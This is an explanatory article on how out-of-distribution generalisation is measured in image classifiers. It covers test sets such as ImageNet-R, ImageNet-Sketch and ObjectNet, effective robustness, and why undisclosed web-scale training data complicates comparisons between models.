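# Testing whether vision models generalise when their training sets differ

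## What "out-of-distribution" means and why it depends on the training set

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to give correct answers on data of a different kind from its training data. In computer vision, the usual example is a model that learned to recognise objects from photographs and must recognise them in sketches or paintings. Researchers measure this ability with test sets of images unlike those used in training. Engineers care about it because a system in use has to handle weather, cameras and styles of picture that its developers never collected. The measurement only works if someone knows which kinds of image were missing from the training data. This has become hard to establish because developers now gather hundreds of millions of training images from the web, and many of them do not publish the collection.

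### Classifiers, distributions and domains

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its output matches most of the known labels in a collection of images called the training set. Developers then measure the model's accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly, on a test set of images not used in training. The best-known image classification dataset is ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images.

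The meaning of a test score depends on where the test images came from. A distribution assigns a probability to every possible pair of image and label. Less formally, it is the population from which a dataset is sampled, with its own mix of objects and styles. A model's training distribution is the population from which its training set was sampled. If developers split one labelled collection at random into a training part and a test part, both parts come from the same distribution. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that such a split is a reasonable way to test in-distribution (ID) generalisation. If X is the image and Y is its label, test data are ID when P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), and out-of-distribution (OOD) when the two differ.

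That definition depends on both distributions, so no test set is OOD by itself. A folder of pencil sketches is OOD for a model trained only on photographs, but it may be ID for a model whose training set included pencil sketches.

The definition also doesn't specify the degree or kind of difference. Researchers describe the kind in terms of domains, which are groups of images that share a style or source, such as photographs, sketches or paintings. The borders between domains are partly a matter of convention. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) uses texture to separate natural images from renditions, which are drawn, painted or otherwise stylised depictions of objects. Images that keep fine-grained texture count as natural, those with flat or simplified texture count as renditions, and collages and other mixed cases are classed as "ambiguous".

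### Generalising to unfamiliar images and detecting them

A photograph of a banana and a charcoal drawing of one look different, but the correct label for both is "banana". Statisticians call it covariate shift when the inputs change but the labelling rule does not. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) defined it as a difference in P(x) between training and test while P(y|x) stays the same. They proposed this definition because researchers used the term inconsistently. Of the definitions they collected, some required the labelling rule to stay fixed and one had it change. They also distinguished covariate shift from prior probability shift, where some classes become more or less common, and from concept shift, where the right label for the same input changes. Real test sets seldom show only one kind of shift. A collection of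 sketches can easily differ from a collection of photographs in its balance of classes as well as in its style.

New classes raise another problem, called semantic shift. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car whose training images show sunny weather. When snow falls, the system should still recognise a car as a car, which is OOD generalisation. When a deer appears and "deer" is not on its list of labels, the system should flag the deer and decline to answer, which is OOD detection. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two kinds of shift as independent axes, and a deer in a snowstorm would be far from the training data on both. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) says that researchers mostly use covariate shift to evaluate generalisation, while detection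 work concentrates on semantic shift.

The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) can mislead because studies use it in two senses. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) assembled a detection benchmark of 655 images that, on expert re-examination, show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When they set each detector to accept 95% of genuine ImageNet images, even the best combination of model and detector wrongly accepted at least 51% of the 655. All of these images come from ImageNet's own validation set, so they match ImageNet in source and style and are OOD only because their subjects are missing from the label list. Studies of sketches and paintings instead call images OOD when the labels stay the same but the look of the images changes.

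### CLIP and zero-shot classification

Until about 2021, the standard classifier had a built-in list of labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, which has no such list and learns from 400 million pairs of images and captions collected from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N images and their N captions (N was 32,768). One network converts each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each caption. Training adjusts both networks so that the lists for the N true pairs point in similar directions and the lists for the N² − N false pairings do not. Together, the trained networks can score how well any text fits any image.

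CLIP can classify images using that score alone. The user writes out the class names, usually inside a template such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP predicts the name whose text fits the image best. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled training examples from the task. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on all 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images.

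Radford and colleagues used "zero-shot" to mean generalisation to unseen datasets, but those datasets can be full of familiar kinds of image, so a zero-shot model may have trained on similar examples. They built their training set by searching for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries. Because the search matched only the text, it would include a painting of a dog as readily as a snapshot. In a footnote, they warn that a zero-shot model can still exploit misleading correlations shared by its pre-training data and the test data.

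### A bound on the error in a new domain

Learning theory gives the dependence on training data a precise form. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier h that learned from a source domain S and has to work in a target domain T. (A domain, for them, is a distribution over inputs together with a rule for labelling them.) They prove that

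ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left-hand side is the target error, the share of target inputs that h gets wrong. The source error ε_S(h) is the same share for fresh source inputs, and an ordinary random-split test estimates it.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the source and target domains differ for the family of classifiers under consideration. Any two classifiers in the family disagree at some rate on source images and at some rate on target images, and d is twice the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs. Half the divergence runs from 0, when every pair disagrees equally often on both domains, to 1. Disagreement matters because if two classifiers give the same answers on nearly every photograph but different answers on half of all sketches, no number of photographs will show which of them to trust on sketches.

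The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family achieves on the two domains. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both, and there is little hope of learning the target from the source alone. For photographs and sketches of the same objects, λ is plausibly small, since people can recognise both. Unlike the covariate-shift definition, the bound allows the labelling rule to differ between domains, and λ accounts for the disagreement.

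The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. By the definition of d, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most ½ d(S, T). Their disagreement on the source is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½ d(S, T) plus λ, where λ is the sum of the two errors of h*.

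Estimating the divergence requires images from both domains but no labels. Ben-David and colleagues describe how to estimate a divergence closely related to d by marking every source image 0 and every target image 1, then training a classifier to tell the groups apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, the domains are close with respect to that family of classifiers, and if it separates them perfectly, the divergence is at its maximum. In practice the result is an approximation, because finding the best separating classifier is computationally intractable for most families.

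The bound is a weak numerical guarantee. It is stated for two-class problems, and it limits the error without predicting it. A large network can probably tell photographs from sketches almost perfectly, in which case half the divergence is close to 1 and the ceiling is near or above 100% error. The bound is useful for its form. The divergence d(S, T) depends on S, so if the sketches stay fixed and the training distribution changes, the divergence changes too, as do the source error and λ. How far out of distribution a test set is therefore depends on the training distribution. If a developer keeps the training set secret, outsiders have no sample of S from which to estimate that distance.

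### Two models, two questions

In an invented comparison of two models, model A's training set contains only photographs, while model B's contains 90% photographs and 10% drawings. On a test set of sketches, A scores 45% and B scores 60%.

Anyone with an archive of sketches to sort should pick B. How B came by its accuracy makes no difference to the archive.

The scores do not show which model generalises further beyond its training data. A's training set contains no sketches, so its 45% measures how well it generalises from photographs to a new domain. B's 60% combines what would have carried over from photographs with what B learned directly from drawings. If B were retrained without the drawings, it might score 35%, which would mean its design generalises less well than A's, or 50%, which would mean it generalises better. The original 60% is compatible with either. Ben-David and colleagues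 show that when a share α of the weight in training falls on the target domain, the gap between the weighted error and the target error is at most (1 − α) times the sum of ½ d(S, T) and λ. If B's drawings came from the same distribution as the test sketches, α would be 0.1 and B's bound would be a tenth lower than A's, even if the two models used the same method.

The comparison therefore mixes up two questions. The first is whether a model will work on these images, and a raw score on representative images answers it, whatever the training set contained. The second is whether the model extends to kinds of image it has not seen, and nobody can answer that without knowing or controlling what the training set contained. The second question matters most to people who cannot list in advance the images their system will receive, because for them a score on sketches is useful mainly as a clue to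 performance on other kinds of image.

Even when the training set is known, a model's better score on sketches may not reflect better OOD generalisation, because the model may simply be a better classifier overall. Yu and colleagues make this point about larger networks, which tend to improve on ID and OOD data together. They recommend separating OOD performance from ID performance, but doubt that subtracting one from the other is the right method, because heavy regularisation (a restraint on the model's parameters during training) can shrink the gap just by lowering the ID score.

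### From one shared training set to many

For most of the 2010s, researchers could treat the two questions as one without much harm. They trained most of the models they compared on ImageNet, which consists mainly of photographs, and designed test sets of sketches and other renditions to differ from it in style. Because S was the same for every model, a higher score on sketches could not come from a training set better suited to the test. But Radford and colleagues pointed out that when nearly every study of distribution shift examines ImageNet models, researchers cannot tell whether a failure comes from deep learning in general or from ImageNet in particular.

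Web-scale training removed the common reference point for what counts as out-of-distribution (OOD), because each developer trains on a different collection. Collections of the size used for CLIP also cover many domains, including renditions, and many models go through several stages of training on different data. Yu and colleagues observe that a pretrained model's drop in performance on a test set may therefore reflect the distance from the test data to the pretraining and training data combined, and they consider how to evaluate such models fairly an open problem. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) defines OOD separately for each training stage, so that an input is OOD for a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data. A sketch can then be OOD for a model's final tuning on ImageNet photographs but ordinary for its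 earlier web-scale training. The paper acknowledges that the reference distributions are often only partly observable, which makes the definition harder to apply to a model with an undisclosed training set.

Benchmark designers now have to argue that their benchmarks are out-of-distribution, which their predecessors could take for granted. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that combine vision and language, claims with 95% confidence that at least 90% of open-source models have training data that overlap with the benchmark's reference images by no more than 5%. This claim is about a population of models as well as a set of images, and closed-source models need a separate argument.

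A test set can also stop being out-of-distribution. ObjectNet, a test set of household objects, uses photographs taken specifically for it, so no model that existed at the time could have trained on them. Yu and colleagues note that later web crawls may collect those photographs, or others like them, for future pretraining.

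## Raw accuracy on fixed sets of sketches, paintings and corrupted photographs

The simplest way to judge generalisation is to run a trained model on a published set of unusual images and count the correct answers. Most of the sets in use date from 2019 and 2020. They usually use ImageNet's class names, so anyone can test an ImageNet classifier on them without retraining it. Most contain images chosen to differ from ImageNet's photographs.

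### How the test sets were made

ImageNetV2 is the mildest of these test sets. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built it for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* to test whether classifiers would keep their accuracy on new images of the same kind. They repeated the procedure behind the original validation set, taking candidate photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet had used, keeping to a similar upload period, and paying crowdworkers to pick out the correctly labelled ones. This gave them 10,000 images across ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept almost the same ranking, which led Recht and colleagues to attribute the drop to slightly harder images rather than years of tuning against the old test set. ImageNetV2 was meant to be in-distribution for ImageNet models, and *Can Biases in ImageNet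 Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) still lists it among the in-distribution tests.

ImageNet-Sketch differs much more from ImageNet. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each of the 1,000 class names, restricted the results to black and white, and deleted irrelevant pictures by hand. They wanted 50 images per class, or 50,000 images, to match the ImageNet validation set. When a class had too few pictures left, they added flipped and rotated copies, so the set contains fewer than 50,000 distinct drawings. Sketches lack the colour and most of the texture of photographs, and a low score doesn't show whether the missing colour or the missing texture caused the errors.

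ImageNet-R (the R stands for "renditions") covers more styles, including paintings, embroidery, origami, tattoos, toys and video-game graphics. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected 30,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes, mostly from Flickr, with searches such as "lighthouse cartoon". Crowdworkers filtered the results and graduate students checked them again. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately collected what ImageNet had excluded, since its annotators were told to accept only photographs. They also added the line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, after removing mirrored duplicates and some faulty images. The two sets therefore overlap, so scores on them are not fully independent evidence. Both also contain some images in the wrong style.

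ObjectNet and ImageNet-A consist of photographs. ObjectNet has about 50,000 pictures in 313 classes, and they vary in camera angle, object pose and background, according to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026). Only 113 of the classes overlap with ImageNet. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) counts 18,574 images in the overlap and puts the early drop from ImageNet accuracy at about 40–45%. Part of that drop may occur because ObjectNet pictures often show several objects, while ImageNet pictures often show one isolated object. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argues that the test therefore confuses recognising an object with finding it in a scene.

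ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 natural images in 200 classes, selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. No single visible property sets them apart from ImageNet. Low scores for networks similar to ResNet-50 partly result from how the images were selected.

ImageNet-C comes closest to isolating a single change. It applies 15 artificial corruptions, including noise, blur, simulated fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five strengths, so each corrupted image can be compared with its clean original. The original score is an error rate relative to that of AlexNet, a 2012 network, and lower is better. Some studies report plain accuracy instead, which is not comparable with that score. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* does this over 19 corruptions. To check whether results on artificial corruptions carry over to real ones, Hendrycks and colleagues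 collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs, and every technique that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on those. ImageNet-C is a weaker test for models trained on web images, because such corruptions are already common on the web.

DomainNet has about 600,000 images of 345 classes in six domains: photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art, infographics and quick doodles from an online drawing game. Its classes differ from ImageNet's, and each domain has its own training images. Researchers can train on some domains and test on another, so whether DomainNet's sketches are OOD depends on the experiment.

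### From AlexNet to CLIP

Early networks scored poorly on renditions. AlexNet correctly labelled 56.5% of ImageNet's validation images in tests by Recht and colleagues, but only 12.0% of ImageNet-Sketch in tests by Wang and colleagues. A ResNet-50 scored 92.1% on ordinary ImageNet images from the 200 ImageNet-R classes, but 36.1% on ImageNet-R. Both networks were trained only on ImageNet, so it was fairly safe to read the drops as failures to generalise from photographs to drawings.

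In 2021 the gap shrank abruptly. Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model, used zero-shot, with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet itself. CLIP scored 88.9% on ImageNet-R against 37.7% for the ResNet, 60.2% against 25.2% on ImageNet-Sketch, and 72.3% against 32.6% on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-A the difference was 77.1% to 2.7%, though the way those images were selected put ResNets at a disadvantage. CLIP's lead was much smaller on ImageNetV2, at 70.1% to 64.3%.

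The result looked like a large advance in generalisation, but CLIP's web images, unlike ImageNet's, had not been limited to photographs.

### Scores of current models

Meta's Perception Encoder and Google's SigLIP 2 are successors to CLIP and can classify images zero-shot. Meta's DINOv3 learns from images without captions, so it has no built-in way to compare an image with a class name. Its developers instead freeze the trained network and fit one final layer, called a linear probe, on ImageNet's labelled photographs to convert the network's output into one of the 1,000 classes.

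The zero-shot scores below come from *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025), and the linear-probe scores come from *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025). Each score is the percentage of correct answers from the largest version of the model. The data size for DINOv3 is calculated from the 142 million images used to train its predecessor, DINOv2, and Meta's statement in *Introducing DINOv3* that the newer model used 12 times as much data.

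| Model | Test method | Training data | What is disclosed | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | Zero-shot | 5.4 billion image-text pairs, then 22 million videos | Publicly available images with web captions; named selection method | 85.4 | 96.5 | 76.5 | 88.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | Zero-shot | 10 billion images | Google's internal WebLI collection | 85.0 | 96.6 | 77.4 | 88.0 |
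| Perception Encoder | Linear probe on ImageNet labels | As above | As above | 89.3 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 80.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | Linear probe on ImageNet labels | As above | As above | 89.1 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 78.6 |
| DINOv3 | Linear probe on ImageNet labels | About 1.7 billion images | Automatically curated collection, with ImageNet images mixed in | 88.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 79.0 |

Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 are only 0.1 points apart on ImageNet-R and 0.2 apart on ObjectNet when used zero-shot, and sampling error alone can produce gaps that small on test sets of this size. Some of the SigLIP 2 scores also come from a competitor. The main zero-shot results in *SigLIP 2* (2025) include ObjectNet but not ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, and Bolya and colleagues, who developed Perception Encoder, ran those two tests on SigLIP 2 themselves.

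Scores on renditions have also stopped rising much. CoCa, a Google model from 2022, already scored 96.5% on ImageNet-R and 77.6% on ImageNet-Sketch in the comparison by Bolya and colleagues. It scored 82.7% on ObjectNet, so the newer models have gained more on unusual photographs than on drawings.

The test method matters more than the choice among these models. With a linear probe, Perception Encoder gains 3.9 points on ImageNet but loses 4.3 on ImageNet-R, 4.6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 8.0 on ObjectNet. SigLIP 2 changes in the same way, plausibly because the new final layer was trained only on ImageNet photographs and relies on cues that work best there. The two teams may also have differed in details such as the list of labels the model could choose from, which has a large effect. When Bolya and colleagues widened ObjectNet from the 113 shared classes to all 313, Perception Encoder's zero-shot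 accuracy fell from 88.2% to 79.0%. Image resolution also affects accuracy. *DINOv2* (2023) reports 78.8% on ImageNet-R for that model's largest version with a linear probe, while Siméoni and colleagues obtained 81.1% with larger images.

A fair comparison therefore uses the same test method for every model. DINOv3 scores 1.1 points below SigLIP 2 on ImageNet-R when both use a probe, but the gap can look like about five points when their scores come from different methods.

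ImageNet can also play a part in training a "zero-shot" model. *SigLIP 2* points out that the developers of DFN, a competing model, chose its training images with a filter network fine-tuned on ImageNet. Bolya and colleagues suspect that JFT-3B, an internal Google dataset used to train several older zero-shot models, is also tuned for ImageNet.

### What a higher score can and cannot explain

A raw score estimates how often a model will be right only on images similar to those in the test set. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Google Street View pictures of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. Its error rate was 27.2% on new pictures from the same source and 28.6% on pictures from an older camera, but 56.7% on pictures from France. None of the techniques they tried helped much with the change of country, although several had clearly helped with renditions.

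The ranking of two models can depend on the test. In the linear-probe results of *DINOv2*, OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on about two billion web images, scores 87.8% on ImageNet-R, while the largest DINOv2 model scores 78.8%. On ImageNet-A, OpenCLIP scores 63.8% and the DINOv2 model 75.9%. Averaging each model's two scores would hide this reversal, which could be informative. OpenCLIP may have seen more drawings in training, or learning from captions may suit drawings better.

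The scores alone cannot settle such questions because several things raise them, including better training methods and larger models. Bolya and colleagues kept their dataset fixed at 2.3 billion image-text pairs while developing Perception Encoder, and stronger random cropping, flipping and changes of brightness and colour added 2.4 points on ObjectNet. The smallest DINOv2 model scores 53.7% on ImageNet-R and the largest 78.8%, with the same 142 million training images.

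Published comparisons between finished models usually change several factors at once. Siméoni and colleagues report that DINOv3 beats DINOv2 by 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet. Between the two versions, Meta made the model about six times larger, used 12 times as much data and revised the training method. The three scores aren't enough to tell how much each change contributed to the improvement, or how many drawings were in the extra data.

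Earlier exposure to the test style is the hardest explanation to rule out. Hendrycks and colleagues faced this problem a year before CLIP, when they tested whether extra training data improved results on ImageNet-R. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million images, lowered its error rate only from 63.9% to 62.8%. Pretraining a larger network on about a billion Instagram images lowered its error rate from 57.5% to 24.2%. Instagram users post plenty of artwork, and nothing suggested that the dataset's makers had filtered it out. The Instagram collection was also some 70 times larger than ImageNet-21K, which may explain part of the difference. But the way Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-R makes exposure more likely. They favoured classes whose renditions were easy to find online, such as strawberries over radiators, and a large web collection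 will tend to contain those same renditions. They concluded that they could not determine whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for the Instagram model without examining the training images.

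## Comparing models after adjusting for in-distribution accuracy

Part of any gap between two models on ImageNet-Sketch may reflect their gap on ImageNet. Researchers can estimate that part from a large group of existing models and subtract it. The remainder shows whether a model does better on unusual images than its ordinary accuracy predicts. The calculation needs a test set to measure ordinary accuracy, and when the models have different training sets, the choice of that test set can determine which model comes out ahead.

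### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) introduces the problem with two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on a standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one percentage point more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the two test sets, compared with 5 for the first. Taori and colleagues wanted a measure that would count the first model as more robust.

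Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that is normal for models with the same ID accuracy. To establish what is normal, they use baseline models, which were trained on ImageNet without any technique meant to improve robustness. They plot each baseline model as a point on a graph, using its ID and OOD accuracy. Both accuracies have to cover the same classes, so the ImageNet accuracy used with ObjectNet covers only the classes that the two test sets share.

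Raw percentages are awkward for fitting a straight line because they stop at 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% also halves a model's errors, while a rise from 50% to 51% hardly changes them. The logit transform allows for this by stretching the scale near its ends:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

It turns 50% into 0, 75% into 1.10 and 99% into 4.60. On this scale the baseline models lie close to a straight line, and an ordinary regression finds its slope w and its intercept b:

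logit(predicted OOD accuracy) = w × logit(ID accuracy) + b

The inverse function, expit(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts the prediction back into a percentage. Effective robustness, written ρ, is the residual, meaning the distance between the model's real score and the prediction:

ρ = OOD accuracy − expit(w × logit(ID accuracy) + b)

Suppose the regression gave w = 0.9 and b = −0.8 (invented values). A model with 75% ID accuracy has a logit of 1.10. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.8 gives 0.19, which converts back to a predicted OOD accuracy of 54.7%. If the model scores 60%, its effective robustness is +5.3 points. A second model, with 85% ID accuracy, has a predicted OOD accuracy of 68.2%. If it scores 65%, its effective robustness is −3.2 points, even though it labels more of the shifted images correctly than the first model.

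*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines effective robustness as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, and notes that this differs from the residual of Taori and colleagues. Two models can have the same residual but different ratios. On the invented line, a model with 75% ID accuracy and the predicted 54.7% OOD accuracy has a ratio of 0.73, and one with 85% ID accuracy and the predicted 68.2% OOD accuracy has a ratio of 0.80, although both have a residual of zero.

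A technique can raise effective robustness while lowering both accuracies, so a positive residual doesn't make a model useful. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the OOD accuracy of a model with a given technique minus that of the same model without it. The two measures had opposite signs for adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered on purpose to fool them. On a test of whether predictions stay correct across nearly identical video frames, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. The ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, which means they were less accurate on this test, on average, than the ordinary ResNet-50.

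### More training data helps, but not always

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, including unmodified photographs and artificial changes such as noise and blur. They fitted their lines to 78 standard models. The lines accounted for nearly all the variation in OOD scores on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and 95% of it on ObjectNet (r² = 0.95). Most techniques for improving robustness left models on or near the line for these natural shifts. Effective robustness on artificial corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24).

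Most of the accurate models that rose above the line had trained on much more data than standard ImageNet. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above it, several networks trained on a billion Instagram images reached 1.5 points, and NoisyStudent, a large network that used 300 million images from Google's internal JFT-300M dataset, reached 1.1. These gains were small. With the extra data, NoisyStudent's accuracy dropped 7.5 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, rather than the expected 8.6.

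Extra data did not always help, though. A ResNet-101 trained on the same JFT-300M collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Taori and colleagues also trained models on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet. Accuracy fell on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but the models stayed on the line. Cutting the number of classes from 1,000 to as few as 125 had the same result. Adding images from the same distribution therefore seems to move a model along the line, while images from a different distribution can raise it above the line. They warn that the experiment with smaller training sets covered only datasets smaller than ImageNet, and that more data might start to help beyond that size.

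The residuals were much larger on ImageNet-R. Models with extra training data reached up to +29.1 points, again with wide variation. Some techniques also worked without extra data. A network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, which distort the training images, reached +11.2 points. One adversarially trained network reached +22.7 and beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points in unadjusted accuracy. These two results are more informative about generalisation than the +29.1 because unnoticed paintings in ImageNet are unlikely to explain them.

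This method does not suit ImageNet-A because the graph of ImageNet-A accuracy against ImageNet accuracy bends too sharply for a single straight line to describe. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 used to select ImageNet-A's images score close to chance on it. Above that level, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A.

### When accuracies fall on a line

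This calculation requires a line to measure from. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested how common such lines are, using more than 3,000 trained models. With the probit transform, a close relative of the logit, the R² was 0.996 from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, 0.997 from CIFAR-10 (a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes) to a later reproduction of it, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years than the training images. Old methods such as nearest-neighbour classification fell on the same lines as deep networks. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of CIFAR-10 data only moved it along the line.

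Ben-David and colleagues' bound does not predict this pattern, but Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model that does. There are two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Inputs from the first scatter around a point μ with standard deviation σ, and inputs from the second scatter around −μ in the same way. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy, on the probit scale, is

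probit(ID accuracy) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

In the shifted domain, the centre moves to αμ + βΔ and the spread changes to γσ, where α, β and γ are fixed positive numbers and Δ is a random direction of length 1. Substituting the new centre and spread gives

probit(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The first term on the right is a straight line with the same slope, α/γ, for every classifier. The second depends on how well the classifier's weights line up with the direction of the shift. If the training data carry no information about Δ, this alignment is very likely to be small, on the order of 1/√d for inputs of d numbers. An image consists of thousands of numbers, so in this model every classifier ends up near the line.

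The second term also shows how a model can rise above the line. Miller and colleagues point out that pretraining data from another distribution may contain information about Δ, which can allow the weights to align with Δ. Sketches in a web collection could plausibly provide this information for a test on sketches. We would therefore expect a positive residual from a model trained on images from the test domain, so a positive residual doesn't prove that a model generalises to unseen domains.

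The same mathematics predicts that the line should fail when the shift changes the correlations among the input numbers, because classifiers with equal ID accuracy can then have different OOD accuracies. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was only 0.44 when the noise was independent from pixel to pixel, but 0.93 when it had the same correlations between pixels as the images.

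The linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy can disappear on real data. Camelyon17 is a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue, and the task is to say whether a patch contains tumour. The OOD images come from a hospital that is not in the training set. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the rate for guessing, to 95% on the new hospital's images. An effective robustness score would mean little here, because ID accuracy barely predicts OOD accuracy.

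Camelyon17 can also show the opposite trend, with OOD accuracy falling as ID accuracy rises. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten random starting points and one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the two accuracies moved in opposite directions as the number of passes changed. The pattern became clearer when they trained sets of classifiers to rely on different features. They also found inverse trends, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

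Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such trends because of the models they selected. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one graph, the inverse trend disappeared, leaving a vertical strip of models with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy. Any baseline used for effective robustness likewise depends on the models used to fit it, and a wider selection might not follow it.

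Inverse trends arise when a feature helps in one distribution and misleads in the other. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, cows usually appear on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that relies on this spurious correlation between background and label will do well on similar pictures and badly on a cow in the desert. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant "nuisance" features can together be enough to make the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy negative.

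In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) question whether a close linear fit between ID and OOD accuracy is a good sign. Models that rely on spurious correlations should fail on new domains, yet on popular benchmarks, models with higher ID accuracy generally have higher OOD accuracy too. They conclude that these benchmarks lack the harmful changes in spurious correlations that they are supposed to test. If they are right, effective robustness is easiest to calculate on the test sets least likely to expose failures caused by spurious correlations.

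A fitted line can also hide failures within a single test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the positive trend can come from pooling very different OOD images into one score. Their search method, OODSelect, finds groups of images with something recognisable in common for which the trend does not hold. ImageNet-R pools many styles, so it could easily have the same problem, and a model's overall residual may differ from its residual on any one style.

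Individual exceptions to the trend are less of a problem, since the method is meant to find them. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on shifts that gradually increase in strength, such as a cartoon style. The convolutional network ConvNeXt was less robust than the transformer DeiT3 despite having higher ID accuracy. Larger models tended to be more robust, partly because their ID accuracy was higher. The gaps between models also widened as the cartoon style grew stronger, so the size of a residual depends on how strongly the test images are stylised.

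*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a way to check whether ID and OOD accuracies fall on a line when the OOD images have no labels. Researchers measure how often pairs of models give the same answer, separately on ID and OOD images. If these agreement rates fall on a line across many pairs, the accuracies tend to as well. The check requires predictions from many models.

### How the reference test set can reverse the result

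Taori and colleagues used ImageNet, or a subset of its classes, as the reference for ordinary accuracy, and researchers continued to do so after CLIP appeared. In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) treated ImageNet as the ID task for every model. They called a model robust if it had at least 75% accuracy on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy under distribution shift. Of more than 200 models, only three met both criteria on natural shifts: CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC, all trained to match images with text. NoisyStudent, the most accurate model in their table, had 88.3% accuracy on ImageNet but kept only 80.7% of it.

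Feuer and colleagues concluded that training on images and text together was one of four properties that robust models share. But CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC were trained on large web collections, so ImageNet was not strictly in-distribution for them. A model tends to lose some accuracy on a reference set that differs from its training data, and the lower reference score makes its OOD score look better by comparison, whether researchers use a ratio or a residual.

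The invented line from earlier shows how large this effect could be. Imagine a web-trained model that scores 80% on images like its training data, 75% on ImageNet and 60% on sketches. For simplicity, suppose the same line applies to both reference sets. With ImageNet as the reference, the model's predicted accuracy on sketches is 54.7%, so its effective robustness is +5.3 points. With images like its training data as the reference, the predicted accuracy is 61.0%, so its effective robustness is −1.0 points.

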